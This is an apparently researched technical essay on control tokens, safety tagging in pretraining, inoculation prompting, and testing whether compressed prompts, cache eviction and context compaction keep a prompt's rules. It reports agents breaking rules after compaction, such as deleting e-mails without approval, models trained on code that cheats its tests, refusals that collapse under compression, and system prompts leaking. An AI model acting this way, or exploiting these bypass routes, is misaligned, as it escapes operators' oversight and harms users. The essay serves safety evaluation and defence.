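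The tag can only be as accurate as the labeller. Take 1,000 segments, of which 50 are bad, and a labeller that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones:

| | Tagged good | Tagged bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually good | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Actually bad | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

Bad text makes up 5% of all segments but only about 0.5% (5 in 936) of those tagged good. A model that imitated the segments tagged good perfectly would still write a bad segment about once in 187, because of the labelling errors. A larger model or a longer training run can't lower this minimum rate, but a labeller that caught 99% of the bad segments would lower it to about 0.05%.

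Eliminating all 19 false flags would only lower the floor from 0.53% to 0.52%. But false flags do affect what the model can write in good mode, because it learns to associate harmless text with the bad tag.

Such errors can be common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a safety classifier to sort documents into six levels of severity. A check of 975 documents from the worst level confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. The false positives included safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records. Tagging all of these as bad would steer the model away from useful technical text. The check covered only flagged documents, so it can't show how much severe text the classifier missed, which determines the floor.

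### Three properties and five training methods

Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three tasks:

| What to avoid | Training text | Labeller | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 1.95 million general documents | A classifier trained on online comments | Probability that the text is toxic |
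| Personal information | 1.95 million general documents | Pattern matching and a name detector | Items found per character |
| Breaches of Python's style guide | 1.5 million Python files | A code checker | Breaches per character |

The paper compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering drops documents with poor average scores and repeats the rest to reach the same number of training tokens. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability p of each token in a bad segment by maximizing log(1 − p) instead of log p. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression give better-scoring text more weight in training.

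With ordinary training, the average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141. Conditional training reduced it to 0.0011, a 13-fold drop, and the score was still falling when training ended. Conditional training was also the only method that was never beaten on both the unwanted behavior and general ability at once. Filtering did better on Python style, but on that task and on personal information it reduced general ability more than any other method. Unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity, and the two weighting methods improved little on any task.

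Conditional training had little effect on ordinary language ability. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the ordinary model averaged 72.1, compared with 71.4 for the toxicity model and 72.5 for the personal-information model. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Conditional training reduced performance more on HumanEval, a test of writing working code, where filtering and both weighting methods matched or beat it. It also made the models' text slightly less varied.

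Korbak and colleagues scored the finished models with the same tools that had tagged the training data, so the measured reductions don't account for content those tools miss. If the toxicity classifier misses a kind of insult, that insult gets a good tag in training and a good score in the test. Measuring how much undesirable content remains would require an independent labeller or people reading a sample.

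The samples were also short, at no more than 128 tokens. For toxicity and personal information, the team put one good tag at the start and blocked both tags after that. For Python, they let the model write a new good tag before each line and removed the tags afterwards. Repeating the tag is probably safer for long replies, since there is evidence that a prompt's influence fades as the text gets longer.

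In a further test, another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would bring out the unwanted behavior. Conditional training kept average scores for toxicity and personal information up to ten times lower than ordinary training did, but the scores were still rising after the last round. For toxicity, the worst prompt found for the ordinary model averaged 0.96, and the worst for the conditional model averaged 0.16. For personal information, the conditional model did worse, at 0.058 compared with 0.036. Its worst prompts were lists of e-mail addresses, a pattern strong enough to override the good tag.

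### Tagging from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models already trained on 50% or 90% of the training text and used tags only for the rest. For personal information, the final scores were 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the second half, and 0.0023 for the last tenth. After one round of adversarial search, a model with late tagging did as badly as the fully tagged model after ten rounds.

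Part of this gap arose because the late models had to learn two new vocabulary entries. The team initialized these to the average of the existing embeddings plus a little noise, but performance still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run. The team also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because its results weren't competitive. The experiment therefore supports early tagging over late tagging, but doesn't settle the choice between conditional training and preference fine-tuning.

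### Keeping the model usable without tags

A model trained only on tagged text may do badly when the tag is missing. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability and barely worsened behavior.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate final phase instead. For the first 90% of training, each document follows the name of its source website. For the last 10%, the model trains on plain documents. Without this final phase, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions when given no website name, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without website names.

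With the final phase, the model did better than an ordinarily trained model, even when used without a tag. It averaged 56.7 on ten tasks after training on 160 billion tokens, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The benefit appeared in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Replacing the website names with meaningless codes also worked, so the tags seem to help mainly by showing which documents belong together.

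The tags still worked at run time after the plain phase. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic text several times less likely than using no address. On common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt started with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it started with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had no direct training in good behavior and had learned only what text from each kind of site looks like.

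Gao and colleagues calculate the loss only on the document, because training the model to predict the website names slightly reduced performance. The drawback for a safety tag is that the model never learns to predict it, so it can't use the tag to flag its own output.

### Quality tags in larger models

Korbak and colleagues mention that PaLM 2, a much larger model from Google, got good results on toxicity with tags on only a fraction of its training data. The largest recent experiments use tags for quality instead of safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model grade documents on writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. They converted each document's overall grade into one of five labels, from low to high, and put the label before the text.

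A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with these labels averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, against 43.1 for ordinary training. It scored 50.2 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 35.8 for ordinary training. In some later tests, training with labels reached the same accuracy as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute used for grading. When used without a label, the model trained with labels did about as well as the ordinary one. The labels therefore helped by letting the model produce text like its best training data on request.

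Cui and colleagues then continued training a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training with tags gave a score 10.3 points higher than ordinary training on HumanEval but 4.7 points lower on another coding test. Further training on mathematics text lowered the model's GSM8K score from 92.1% to 78.3% without tags and 87.5% with them. The comparison needs the starting score because tagging reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

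Developers may not have to label all their training text. In a test on a general mixture of text, labelling only the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data, gave an average score of 53.1, compared with 53.2 for labelling everything. Replacing the labels with one or two sentences of criticism raised the average to 55.7. These results make it plausible that control tokens work in models of this size, but a quality benchmark can't show whether a safety label would still work if a determined user tried to bypass it.

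### Using a tag as a warning

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a harmfulness tag at random positions in unsafe segments and leaves safe text untagged. The number of tags equals 5% of the segment's length, so a 1,000-token unsafe segment gets about 50. Because the tag can appear anywhere in unsafe text, the model learns to predict it partway through such text, and the tag's probability can serve as a continuous warning that the text is unsafe.

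Safe Beam Search develops several possible replies at once, checks how likely the harmfulness tag is to come next in each, and drops the replies where it is most likely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same settings, with ten candidates and the most unsafe half discarded. With this search, adding the tags and other safety measures earlier in pretraining made the model more helpful on ordinary requests, though it also refused slightly more of them. Generating ten candidates takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one reply.

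Blocking the tag for bad text takes much less compute than a search that uses the tag's probability, but it only stops the model from writing the tag before switching to bad text. The search can also catch a reply that turns bad without the tag, provided the model gives the tag a high probability there.

### Switching between several modes

Conditional training can cover more than one property. A developer could tag deceit, sexual content, anger and criminal advice separately, and each operator could block the tags that don't suit the setting. For example, an operator might allow angry characters in a tool for novelists but block the anger tag in a customer service bot. Operators could make these choices at run time without retraining, as long as the tags still work when combined or nested.

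This approach turns the problem of controlling a model's behavior into one of classifying human writing. Classification is probably easier, because the people who wrote the training text weren't trying to fool the classifier. But the classifier must distinguish bad behavior from descriptions of it. For example, a news report that quotes a fraudulent e-mail isn't deceptive. If the classifier tags such reports as deceit, a model with that tag blocked might be unable to warn anyone about fraud.

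Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, add modes like these during fine-tuning. They have Qwen3-8B answer each risky request in three ways: helpfully within a safety policy, without any safety limits, and with a refusal. They then train the same model on all three answers, with a different random string in the system prompt for each mode. At run time, the server selects a mode by inserting its string. For example, it can switch to refusals when a separate filter flags a request.

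The model produces the answers with the written policy in its prompt, then trains on them without the policy. The string therefore becomes both a control token and a distilled prompt, and the choice of prompt determines the label. This is a practical way to make control tokens for instructions too specific to appear in web text, such as one company's refund rules. It also has the weaknesses of distillation, since the token will cover only the rules that are relevant to the training requests.

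In its safe mode, the model lost 3.8% of its safety score under adversarial prompts, compared with an average of 21.5% for other models. A safe and useful answer earns full marks, a refusal earns half marks and an unsafe answer earns none. The researchers' own classifier assigned the scores and agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of 2,540 answers.

Si and colleagues intend the unrestricted mode for internal testing, but it stays in the weights of the public model. The main objection to using control tokens for safety is that a model that learns what the bad tag means also learns to behave badly on request. A software error could select the wrong mode, and anyone who obtained the weights could select it on purpose. An ordinary model can also write insults, so for toxicity the tag mostly makes an existing ability easier to use. The objection is more serious when the bad-mode training teaches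 the model something it couldn't do before.

Before publishing a model, a developer could distil its good mode into a new model that has never seen the tags. The new model would have no switch for the bad mode, but testers would still need to check whether the bad behavior was gone. Filtering the training data avoids teaching the bad mode, but Korbak and colleagues measured a loss of capability when they did this.

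### Asking for the bad behavior during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) request an unwanted behavior during training so that the model links the behavior to the request and doesn't show it in normal use. Their training data teaches something useful along with something unwanted. In one dataset, the code passes its tests by cheating. They add a request for the cheating to every training prompt, such as an instruction to hard-code the solution. After training, they use the model without that instruction, and it cheats less than a model trained on the same data with ordinary prompts.

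They suggest that the instruction removes the pressure to learn the behavior. Suppose a model gives a particular cheating answer a probability of 0.05 with an ordinary prompt and 0.9 when the prompt asks for cheating. The losses are −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Training with the ordinary prompt has to change the model a lot before it produces the answer, while training with the instruction leaves little to learn because the answer is already likely.

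This reverses context distillation, because the added prompt keeps the behavior tied to the request instead of making it the model's default. The prompt works much like a "bad" tag, but uses ordinary words whose meanings the model has already learned. The developer doesn't need to label each segment, but does need to know which behavior to name.

The method reduced unwanted behavior in all four settings the team tested, without much loss of the useful skill. It also worked better than training on unchanged prompts and adding a safety instruction only at run time. Irrelevant instructions had a much smaller effect. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally reduced it more afterwards, so a developer can compare candidates without training on each one. The correlation was noisy, though, and some prompts worked on a base model that didn't follow them before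 training.

The protection weakened in some cases when training went on longer, and some inoculated models became more willing to follow harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, though they cite concurrent work by Azarbal and colleagues that reduced cheating during reinforcement learning. An operator using the method should test the model both with and without the request, because the method is meant to make the behavior conditional on the request rather than remove it.

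### Who may issue a control token

Only the operator should be able to issue a safety tag, because a tag that users can choose themselves protects nobody. Ideally, the tag is a reserved vocabulary entry that the software never produces from a user's message, an uploaded document or a web page. The server adds the tag when it assembles the input, and blocks the model from writing tags that would change its mode. Website names and written quality labels don't meet this standard because they are ordinary text that users can type. This matters little when a label requests better mathematics, but would be a serious problem if it turned off refusals. Si and colleagues keep their random strings on the server, so the protection depends on the strings staying secret. None of these measures restrains someone who runs the model on their own server.

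Reserving the tag doesn't stop other text from competing with it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a tag, the model has to infer the style *f* from the text so far:

p(next word | text) = Σ_f p(next word | text, f) × p(f | text)

Whoever writes the text can influence how likely the model thinks each style is. Suppose a rude word has a probability of 0.001 in Wikipedia style and 0.05 in Reddit style. If the model gives Reddit a probability of 10% and Wikipedia 90%, the rude word gets about 0.006. If a user's message raises Reddit to 90%, the word gets about 0.045. A control signal that fixes the style as Wikipedia removes this influence, though the text can still affect the word's probability within that style.

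Their 3-billion-parameter model keeps the control signal in a separate part of the network, where it can influence the text but the text can't alter it. The model has 844 features instead of two tags. Each feature has a plain-language description and can be marked as present, absent or unspecified for the next stretch of text. An operator can describe the wanted behavior in a sentence, which a small trained component turns into features. Having so many features also makes it less likely that a developer will discover after pretraining that an important property has no tag.

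The team measured how much of the steered behavior remained after an automated attacker added text to the user's request. In the first attack, their model, which has a separate channel for steering, kept 92%, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-3B steered by an ordinary prompt. Much of that difference may come from training on steered conversations, because an older model fine-tuned on them, with the instruction in its prompt, kept 85%. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated 21 of 47 steered behaviors in the fine-tuned model but only 2 of 37 in the model with the separate channel.

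The channel protects against attacks made through text, but an attacker who could change the model's internal activations weakened the steering about as much as in other models. Castillo and colleagues also warn that text might influence the features the model predicts for itself, although they expect this to require access to the weights. Labelling also takes a lot of compute. The team repeated a 54-billion-token dataset almost ten times, and estimates that labelling enough text to avoid this would take about half as much compute as pretraining. The finished model scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned older model and 57.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on far more data.

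## Testing whether the compressed form still follows the prompt

Most compressed forms come with a score that averages over many queries. But a behavioral prompt is a list of separate rules, and a compressed form can lose one with hardly any effect on the average. An operator has to test each rule separately to find out whether the compressed form still follows it.

### A test for each rule

The test has six steps:

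1. Split the prompt into separate rules, each with one behavior that a person or a program can check. "Be friendly and keep answers under 120 words" becomes two rules.
2. For each rule, write queries that trigger it, some directly and some in disguise. Add near misses, which look similar but fall outside the rule.
3. Run every query with no prompt, with the full prompt and with the compressed form, keeping the model and its settings the same.
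4. Score each answer on the rule it tests, using code wherever code can do it.
5. Report the three compliance rates for each rule, along with the number of queries.
6. Repeat the test late in long conversations and, for an agent, on the actions it takes.

Suppose a hotel's prompt tells the model never to quote prices for groups of more than 12, and to pass those requests to the sales team. In a direct trigger, a guest asks what 20 people would pay for two nights. In a disguised trigger, a guest asks for ten double rooms for a wedding without giving a head count. In a near miss, a guest asks about a family of five, and the model should quote a price. Without near misses in the test, a compressed form that sent everyone to the sales team would get a perfect score.

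*DUET* (2026) uses a similar mix of queries in a benchmark for business prohibitions. The benchmark covers private information, safety limits, company-specific content such as competitors, details of the model's tools, and internal procedures. An operator could use these five groups as a checklist when writing triggers.

The no-prompt condition shows how often the model would follow a rule anyway, and the full-prompt condition shows how well the original text works. These invented results show what the hotel's report could look like:

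| Rule | No prompt | Full prompt | Compressed form | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 70% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Answers under 120 words | 35% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| No prices for large groups | 5% | 98% | 40% | 38% |

The compressed form has mostly lost the third rule. But if only one request in 200 comes from a large group, that loss lowers the hotel's overall success rate by about 0.3 points, which is too little to notice in an average.

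Two conditions can also have equal rates but differ on individual queries. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measures the share of requests refused by the original model that the compressed version answers. If the original refuses 180 of 200 requests and the compressed version answers 15 of those, the share is 8.3%. The compressed version might also refuse 15 requests that the original answered, which would leave the totals identical. The same method works for any rule, by counting the queries where only the original follows it and those where only the compressed version does. If the model samples its answers, some will change by chance, and running the full prompt twice gives a baseline for how many.

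### Why headline retention misleads

Compression studies often report retention, the compressed form's score divided by the full prompt's score. This gives the compressed form credit for everything the model can do without a prompt. The gap closed removes that credit:

gap closed = (compressed − no prompt) / (full prompt − no prompt)

The table applies both measures to the Behavior-Equivalent Token of Dong and colleagues.

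| Test and model | Retention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| RoleLLM, Llama-3.2-1B | 98.2% | 97% |
| RoleLLM, Llama-3.2-3B | 101.7% | 105% |
| RoleLLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.5% | 65% |
| RoleLLM, Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 97% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 98.6% | 62% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 100.1% | 101% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 97% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100.9% | 106% |

On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B scores 43.57 with the full prompt, 42.97 with the token and 42.01 with no prompt. The token therefore retains 98.6% of the full-prompt score but recovers only about 62% of the prompt's gain, or 0.96 of 1.56 points. On the role-play test RoleLLM, retention differs by less than three points between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, but the token recovers 65% of the prompt's gain for Llama-3.1-8B and 97% for Qwen3-4B. With Qwen3-30B as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the share recovered for Llama-3.1-8B falls to 58%.

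The gap closed becomes unreliable when the prompt makes little difference. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, the scores from five training runs differed by less than half a point, yet the gap closed ranged from 43% to 72%. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the sampling error on each score is around 1.4 points, almost as large as the prompt's effect. An operator should publish the three raw scores next to the percentage, and write better triggers for any rule where the first two conditions barely differ.

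The 97% gap closed on RoleLLM is an average over everything in the prompt, including the ban on revealing that the model is an AI. Dong and colleagues show an example in which the model, given the token, follows that ban while playing Twilight Sparkle, but they don't measure how often it does so. A judge comparing whole answers could prefer a lively one that breaks the ban.

### Rare rules and the size of the test

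A training set of 150 queries, about the size Dong and colleagues recommend, can easily miss a rule that applies to one query in 200. If the queries come at random from ordinary traffic, the probability is

(1 − 1/200)^150 ≈ 0.47

If a prompt has 20 rules this rare, about nine of them would be missing from the training queries. The operator would need about 600 queries for a 95% chance of including a given rule even once, and one example may not be enough to learn it. Writing a few queries that trigger each rule takes much less work. A test set of 150 queries drawn from the same traffic would also miss a given rule about half the time.

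A search that rewards shorter prompts makes the problem worse, because deleting a rule that no test query triggers doesn't lower the score. Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026) describe an example from DoorDash, a food delivery company, in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*. They used an automated search to shorten the 36,336 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions behind an agent that serves merchants. One candidate dropped a passage on how to fill in the store identifier, and a check on that round's queries rejected it. A later candidate inherited the deletion and passed, probably because the new round's queries didn't exercise the rule. A second check looked for the rule's text, but it matched a similar instruction elsewhere in the prompt and passed the candidate. Only a separate test of the sales instructions showed that their score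 had fallen from 0.90 to 0.00.

The remedy is to check every candidate against every mandatory rule and give a score of zero to any that breaks one. With this gate, the search shortened the prompt by 3.5% to 7.6%, depending on the model. Scores on 196 held-out queries rose by 0.118 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95% confidence interval 0.073 to 0.164) and did not detectably change for the Gemini and OpenAI models. These reductions are tiny compared with those from learned tokens, but people can still read the resulting prompt. A longer search might shorten it further.

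The held-out average can't replace the gate because the agent has ten skills, and the 196 queries include only about 20 per skill. Even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

The rule of three gives a quick way to choose a test size. If a test has *n* independent trials and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The exact limit is the *p* that solves

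(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For *n* = 300, *p* is 0.0099, so a clean record over 300 triggers means a failure rate of at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 triggers without a failure. If 500 of the hotel's 100,000 monthly requests come from large groups, a 1% failure rate would mean about five forbidden price quotes a month, and the operator has to decide whether that is acceptable.

This works only if the trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same question reveal little about other ways to ask for a group price. The limit also applies only to the kind of query tested, so a test of 300 polite requests doesn't cover a customer who argues.

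Testing a prompt with 20 rules, using 300 triggers per rule under each of three conditions, takes 18,000 answers. That is practical for one important prompt but not for thousands of customers' prompts. An operator could keep 300 triggers for each prohibition and use 60 for each rule about tone, where a limit of 5% is good enough.

### Which rules disappear when a server trims the cache

Cache eviction clearly shows how compression can favor one rule over another, because researchers can count what it removes. The server computes the keys and values for the whole prompt, then deletes some of them to save memory. An eviction policy determines which tokens' keys and values stay.

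Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five compression policies on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They started with 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check. As the cache shrank, different kinds of instruction failed at very different rates. When the StreamingLLM policy kept most of the cache, for example, the Llama model almost always followed instructions about which language to use, but compliance fell quickly as the policy removed more entries. Prompts with several instructions also degraded earlier than prompts with one. Instruction difficulty therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and part of it comes from how the policy divides the cache space.

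Their main case study used a system prompt with a confidentiality rule followed by a task instruction. The rule required the model to reply "I can't assist with that request" to questions about its instructions. The researchers compressed only this system prompt, then either gave the model a normal request or asked it to repeat its instructions.

With most policies, the models still did the task well at high compression, but they began to recite the instructions they were supposed to protect. An operator who tested only the task would have seen almost nothing wrong. Leakage fell again at the highest compression levels because too little of the prompt remained to recite. A low leakage score alone is therefore poor evidence that the rule against reciting the instructions survived compression.

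Order had a large effect. When the task instruction came first and the confidentiality rule second, task performance dropped quickly instead. The cause was what Chen, Geh and colleagues call eviction bias, meaning that a policy deletes a larger share of one instruction than of another. StreamingLLM is the simplest example, since it keeps the first four tokens and then the most recent ones. Take a confidentiality rule of 80 tokens followed by a task instruction of 120, and a server that keeps half of the 200 entries:

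| Part of the prompt | Ordinary StreamingLLM keeps | Fair version keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rule (80 tokens) | 4 (5%) | 41 (51%) |
| Task instruction (120 tokens) | 96 (80%) | 59 (49%) |

The researchers' fix, fair eviction, gives each instruction space in proportion to its length, then applies the usual eviction policy within each instruction. They also tried a whitelist that protects chosen words from deletion, which in their test were the phrase that forbids disclosure and gives the set reply.

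The benefit is half the gain in task accuracy plus half the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages when the server deletes 40% to 70% of the entries.

| Policy | What it keeps | Fair eviction, Llama / Qwen | Whitelist, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four tokens and the most recent ones | 0.220 / 0.183 | 0.196 / 0.169 |
| SnapKV | Tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most | 0.047 / 0.048 | 0.051 / 0.124 |
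| TOVA | Tokens that the final token attends to most | 0.025 / 0.016 | 0.028 / 0.070 |
| H2O | Tokens with the most attention from later ones | 0.006 / 0.020 | 0.020 / 0.114 |
| K-Norm | Tokens whose keys have the smallest length | 0.024 / 0.014 | 0.001 / 0.082 |

A gain of 0.220 is substantial, equivalent to a 0.44 drop in leakage if task accuracy stayed the same. Many of the other gains are small, and several are no larger than the variation the researchers report. When they included milder compression in the average, fair eviction made K-Norm on the Qwen model slightly worse.

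Evicting tokens evenly across instructions also isn't enough. K-Norm had the least eviction bias of the five methods, but it kept the wrong tokens within each instruction, so the model followed both parts of the prompt less well. Fair eviction assumes that all the instructions matter equally and that the developer has marked where each begins and ends. An operator who cares more about confidentiality than style could give the confidentiality rule a larger share of the retained tokens.

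With prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the model failed to follow the confidentiality rule even when the server deleted nothing. A tester who hadn't also tested the full prompt would have blamed compression for that failure.

An operator can't count tokens this way in a learned vector, because all the rules share the same few thousand numbers. If training favors one rule over another, the operator will find out only from the models' answers.

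### Refusals that come from the model's own training

Compression can also weaken behavior that the prompt never mentions. Models refuse many harmful requests because of their safety training. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested whether models still refuse when the requests are compressed. They used ICAE, which turns text into a fixed number of vectors, and ARC-Encoder, which averages neighboring tokens. The table shows the percentage of requests refused from HarmBench and AdvBench, two public sets of harmful requests, before and after compression.

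| Model and compressor | Researchers' own requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8 → 10.9 | 57.5 → 16.5 | 62.7 → 20.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4 → 85.9 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 91.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 20.5 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 23.5 | 42.9 → 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Encoder | 96.2 → 36.5 | 84.0 → 47.5 | 93.5 → 70.2 |

Refusals fell in all 12 comparisons, by amounts that varied widely between models. The models could still interpret the compressed requests. When asked about methods of blackmail, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B declined the plain-text version but gave strategies in response to the compressed one. The available ARC-Encoders worked with base models, so Nguyen and Lin first had to fine-tune them on general instruction data. If that data contains few refusals, it could account for some of the drop in the ARC-Encoder results.

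Their explanation is that the compressors learned to preserve a text's content, and nothing in that training rewards them for preserving whatever triggers a refusal. To test this, they looked for a refusal direction in each model's activations. At every layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations at the last prompt token whether the model would refuse. The classifier's weights *w* define a direction, and the score for a request with activations *h* is

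s = w · h

A high score means the activations look like those that come before a refusal. For harmful requests that the models refused in plain text, the scores were positive at all layers. After ICAE compression they turned negative, and at most layers they closely followed the scores of requests the models would answer.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The classifier was trained only on uncompressed requests, and compressed ones may differ from its training data for other reasons.

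Nguyen and Lin's repair, Memory Steering, changes the vectors before the model reads them. They compressed each training request twice, once as written and once with a note added that it violates the model's safety guidelines. The average difference between the two versions gives a direction Δ_k for each vector position *k*. A small classifier then estimates the probability p_k that a vector carries harmful intent, and the software updates the vector m_k:

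m_k′ = m_k + α · p_k · Δ_k

With a strength α of 2, a vector that looks harmful (p = 0.9) moves by 1.8 times the difference, while one that looks safe (p = 0.05) moves by only 0.1 times the difference. This gate kept false refusals near zero, whereas without it the models, especially Llama-2, refused many harmless requests.

At α = 2, refusals by the Mistral model rose from 16.5% to 57.5% on HarmBench, exactly the uncompressed rate. On AdvBench they rose from 20.4% to 81.2%, well above the uncompressed rate of 62.7%. The extra refusals on AdvBench may be good for safety, but they make the repaired model less faithful to the one the operator started with. Answers to harmless requests were about as good as before the repair, with 31 wins, 27 losses and 98 ties for Mistral.

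The repair shows that the models can still refuse when something in the vectors marks a request as forbidden, but not that the compressed request contained the original trigger, because the note adds a new trigger. The method also needs a fixed number of vectors, so it works with ICAE but not with ARC-Encoder.

In these experiments, the vectors replaced the user's entire request. If an operator compresses only the system prompt, the request stays as ordinary text, and the model's safety training can respond to its wording as usual. The drop from 62.8% to 10.9% therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of compressing a system prompt, which is probably much smaller. Safety training doesn't protect refusals that depend on the prompt itself, such as the hotel's ban on group prices.

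Trimming or rounding the cache can weaken refusals too. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) found that keeping a quarter of the tokens raised the success rate of one kind of attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 44.0% to 50.6%. Xu and colleagues studied quantization, which stores each cached number with fewer bits, in 11 models. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so a team that watched only perplexity would have missed the change. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. Even a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest size tested, lost 98.4% at 2 bits. Each combination of model and compression setting needs its own test, and standard sets of harmful requests are easy to add to tests of the prompt's own rules.

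### Long chats and agent tasks

Dong and colleagues scored the Behavior-Equivalent Token on one answer at a time, so their results don't show how well it works over a long task. The closest evidence comes from context compaction, which coding agents use when a conversation nears the model's limit. The software has a model summarize the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary, so a rule in the original survives only if the summary repeats it.

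Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested this with large commercial models. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't wrap existing code. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers forced more frequent compaction. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

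In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that rules about how to reach a result survived least often. Users' preferences usually survived best, but at most 36% of them did. Across all the compaction methods tested, 17% of the rules survived on average. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting words, kept essentially none of them in conversations of about 100,000 tokens. Any compression test should therefore include the most triggers for prohibitions and process rules.

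*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) used conditions close to the three in the fidelity test. Seven models worked through a long session and then got a request that would break a rule. A program checked each model's action, for example whether an e-mail went to an address outside the company. The models broke the rule in 47% of sessions when they never saw it, in none when it was still in view, and in 30% after compaction summarized the session. The summaries therefore closed only about 36% of the gap between never seeing the rule and having it in view.

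DeepSeek-V4 had violations in 59% of sessions with compaction, compared with 37% of sessions with no rule. Each figure comes from 27 sessions, so the difference could be due to chance.

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms like not deleting a production database. The models follow many of those norms without instructions. A test made up mainly of obvious safety requests would therefore make almost any compression method look good.

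The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software always preserves. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. A learned token in a preserved system message should also survive compaction, but its effect could still weaken as the conversation grows. An operator can check for this by placing the same trigger after 1, 10 and 50 turns and comparing the compressed form with the full prompt at each point.

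The evidence suggests that missing rules are the main cause of violations, rather than shorter context in general. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents crossed their limits in 87% of cases when the compacted context left out the rules, and never when it kept them. The successful repairs keep the rules outside the compressed part. Chen's version copies them back in after every summary, which adds about 47 tokens, and it reduced violations to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a small model to collect rules from the user's messages and append them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules and raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. Their test questions had two options, so 54% was close to guessing.

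These repairs support keeping a system prompt's most important rules in plain text, but those rules still need testing. In another experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, an agent was instructed not to delete e-mails without approval. It deleted none in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions.

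## Combining, ordering and nesting learned tokens

An operator with several learned tokens will probably want to use them together. A hotel might have one token for its tone, one for answering in French and one for keeping answers short. Each token can pass its own tests and still fail alongside the others, because it was trained with nothing else in the prompt.

Let A and B be two written rules, and let *a* and *b* be the tokens that stand for them. Distillation matches *a* to A and *b* to B in separate runs. To use both tokens at once, the operator needs a different quantity to be small:

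KL( p(y | A, B, x) ‖ p(y | a, b, x) )

Neither training run measures this, so it can be large even if each token matches its own rule perfectly.

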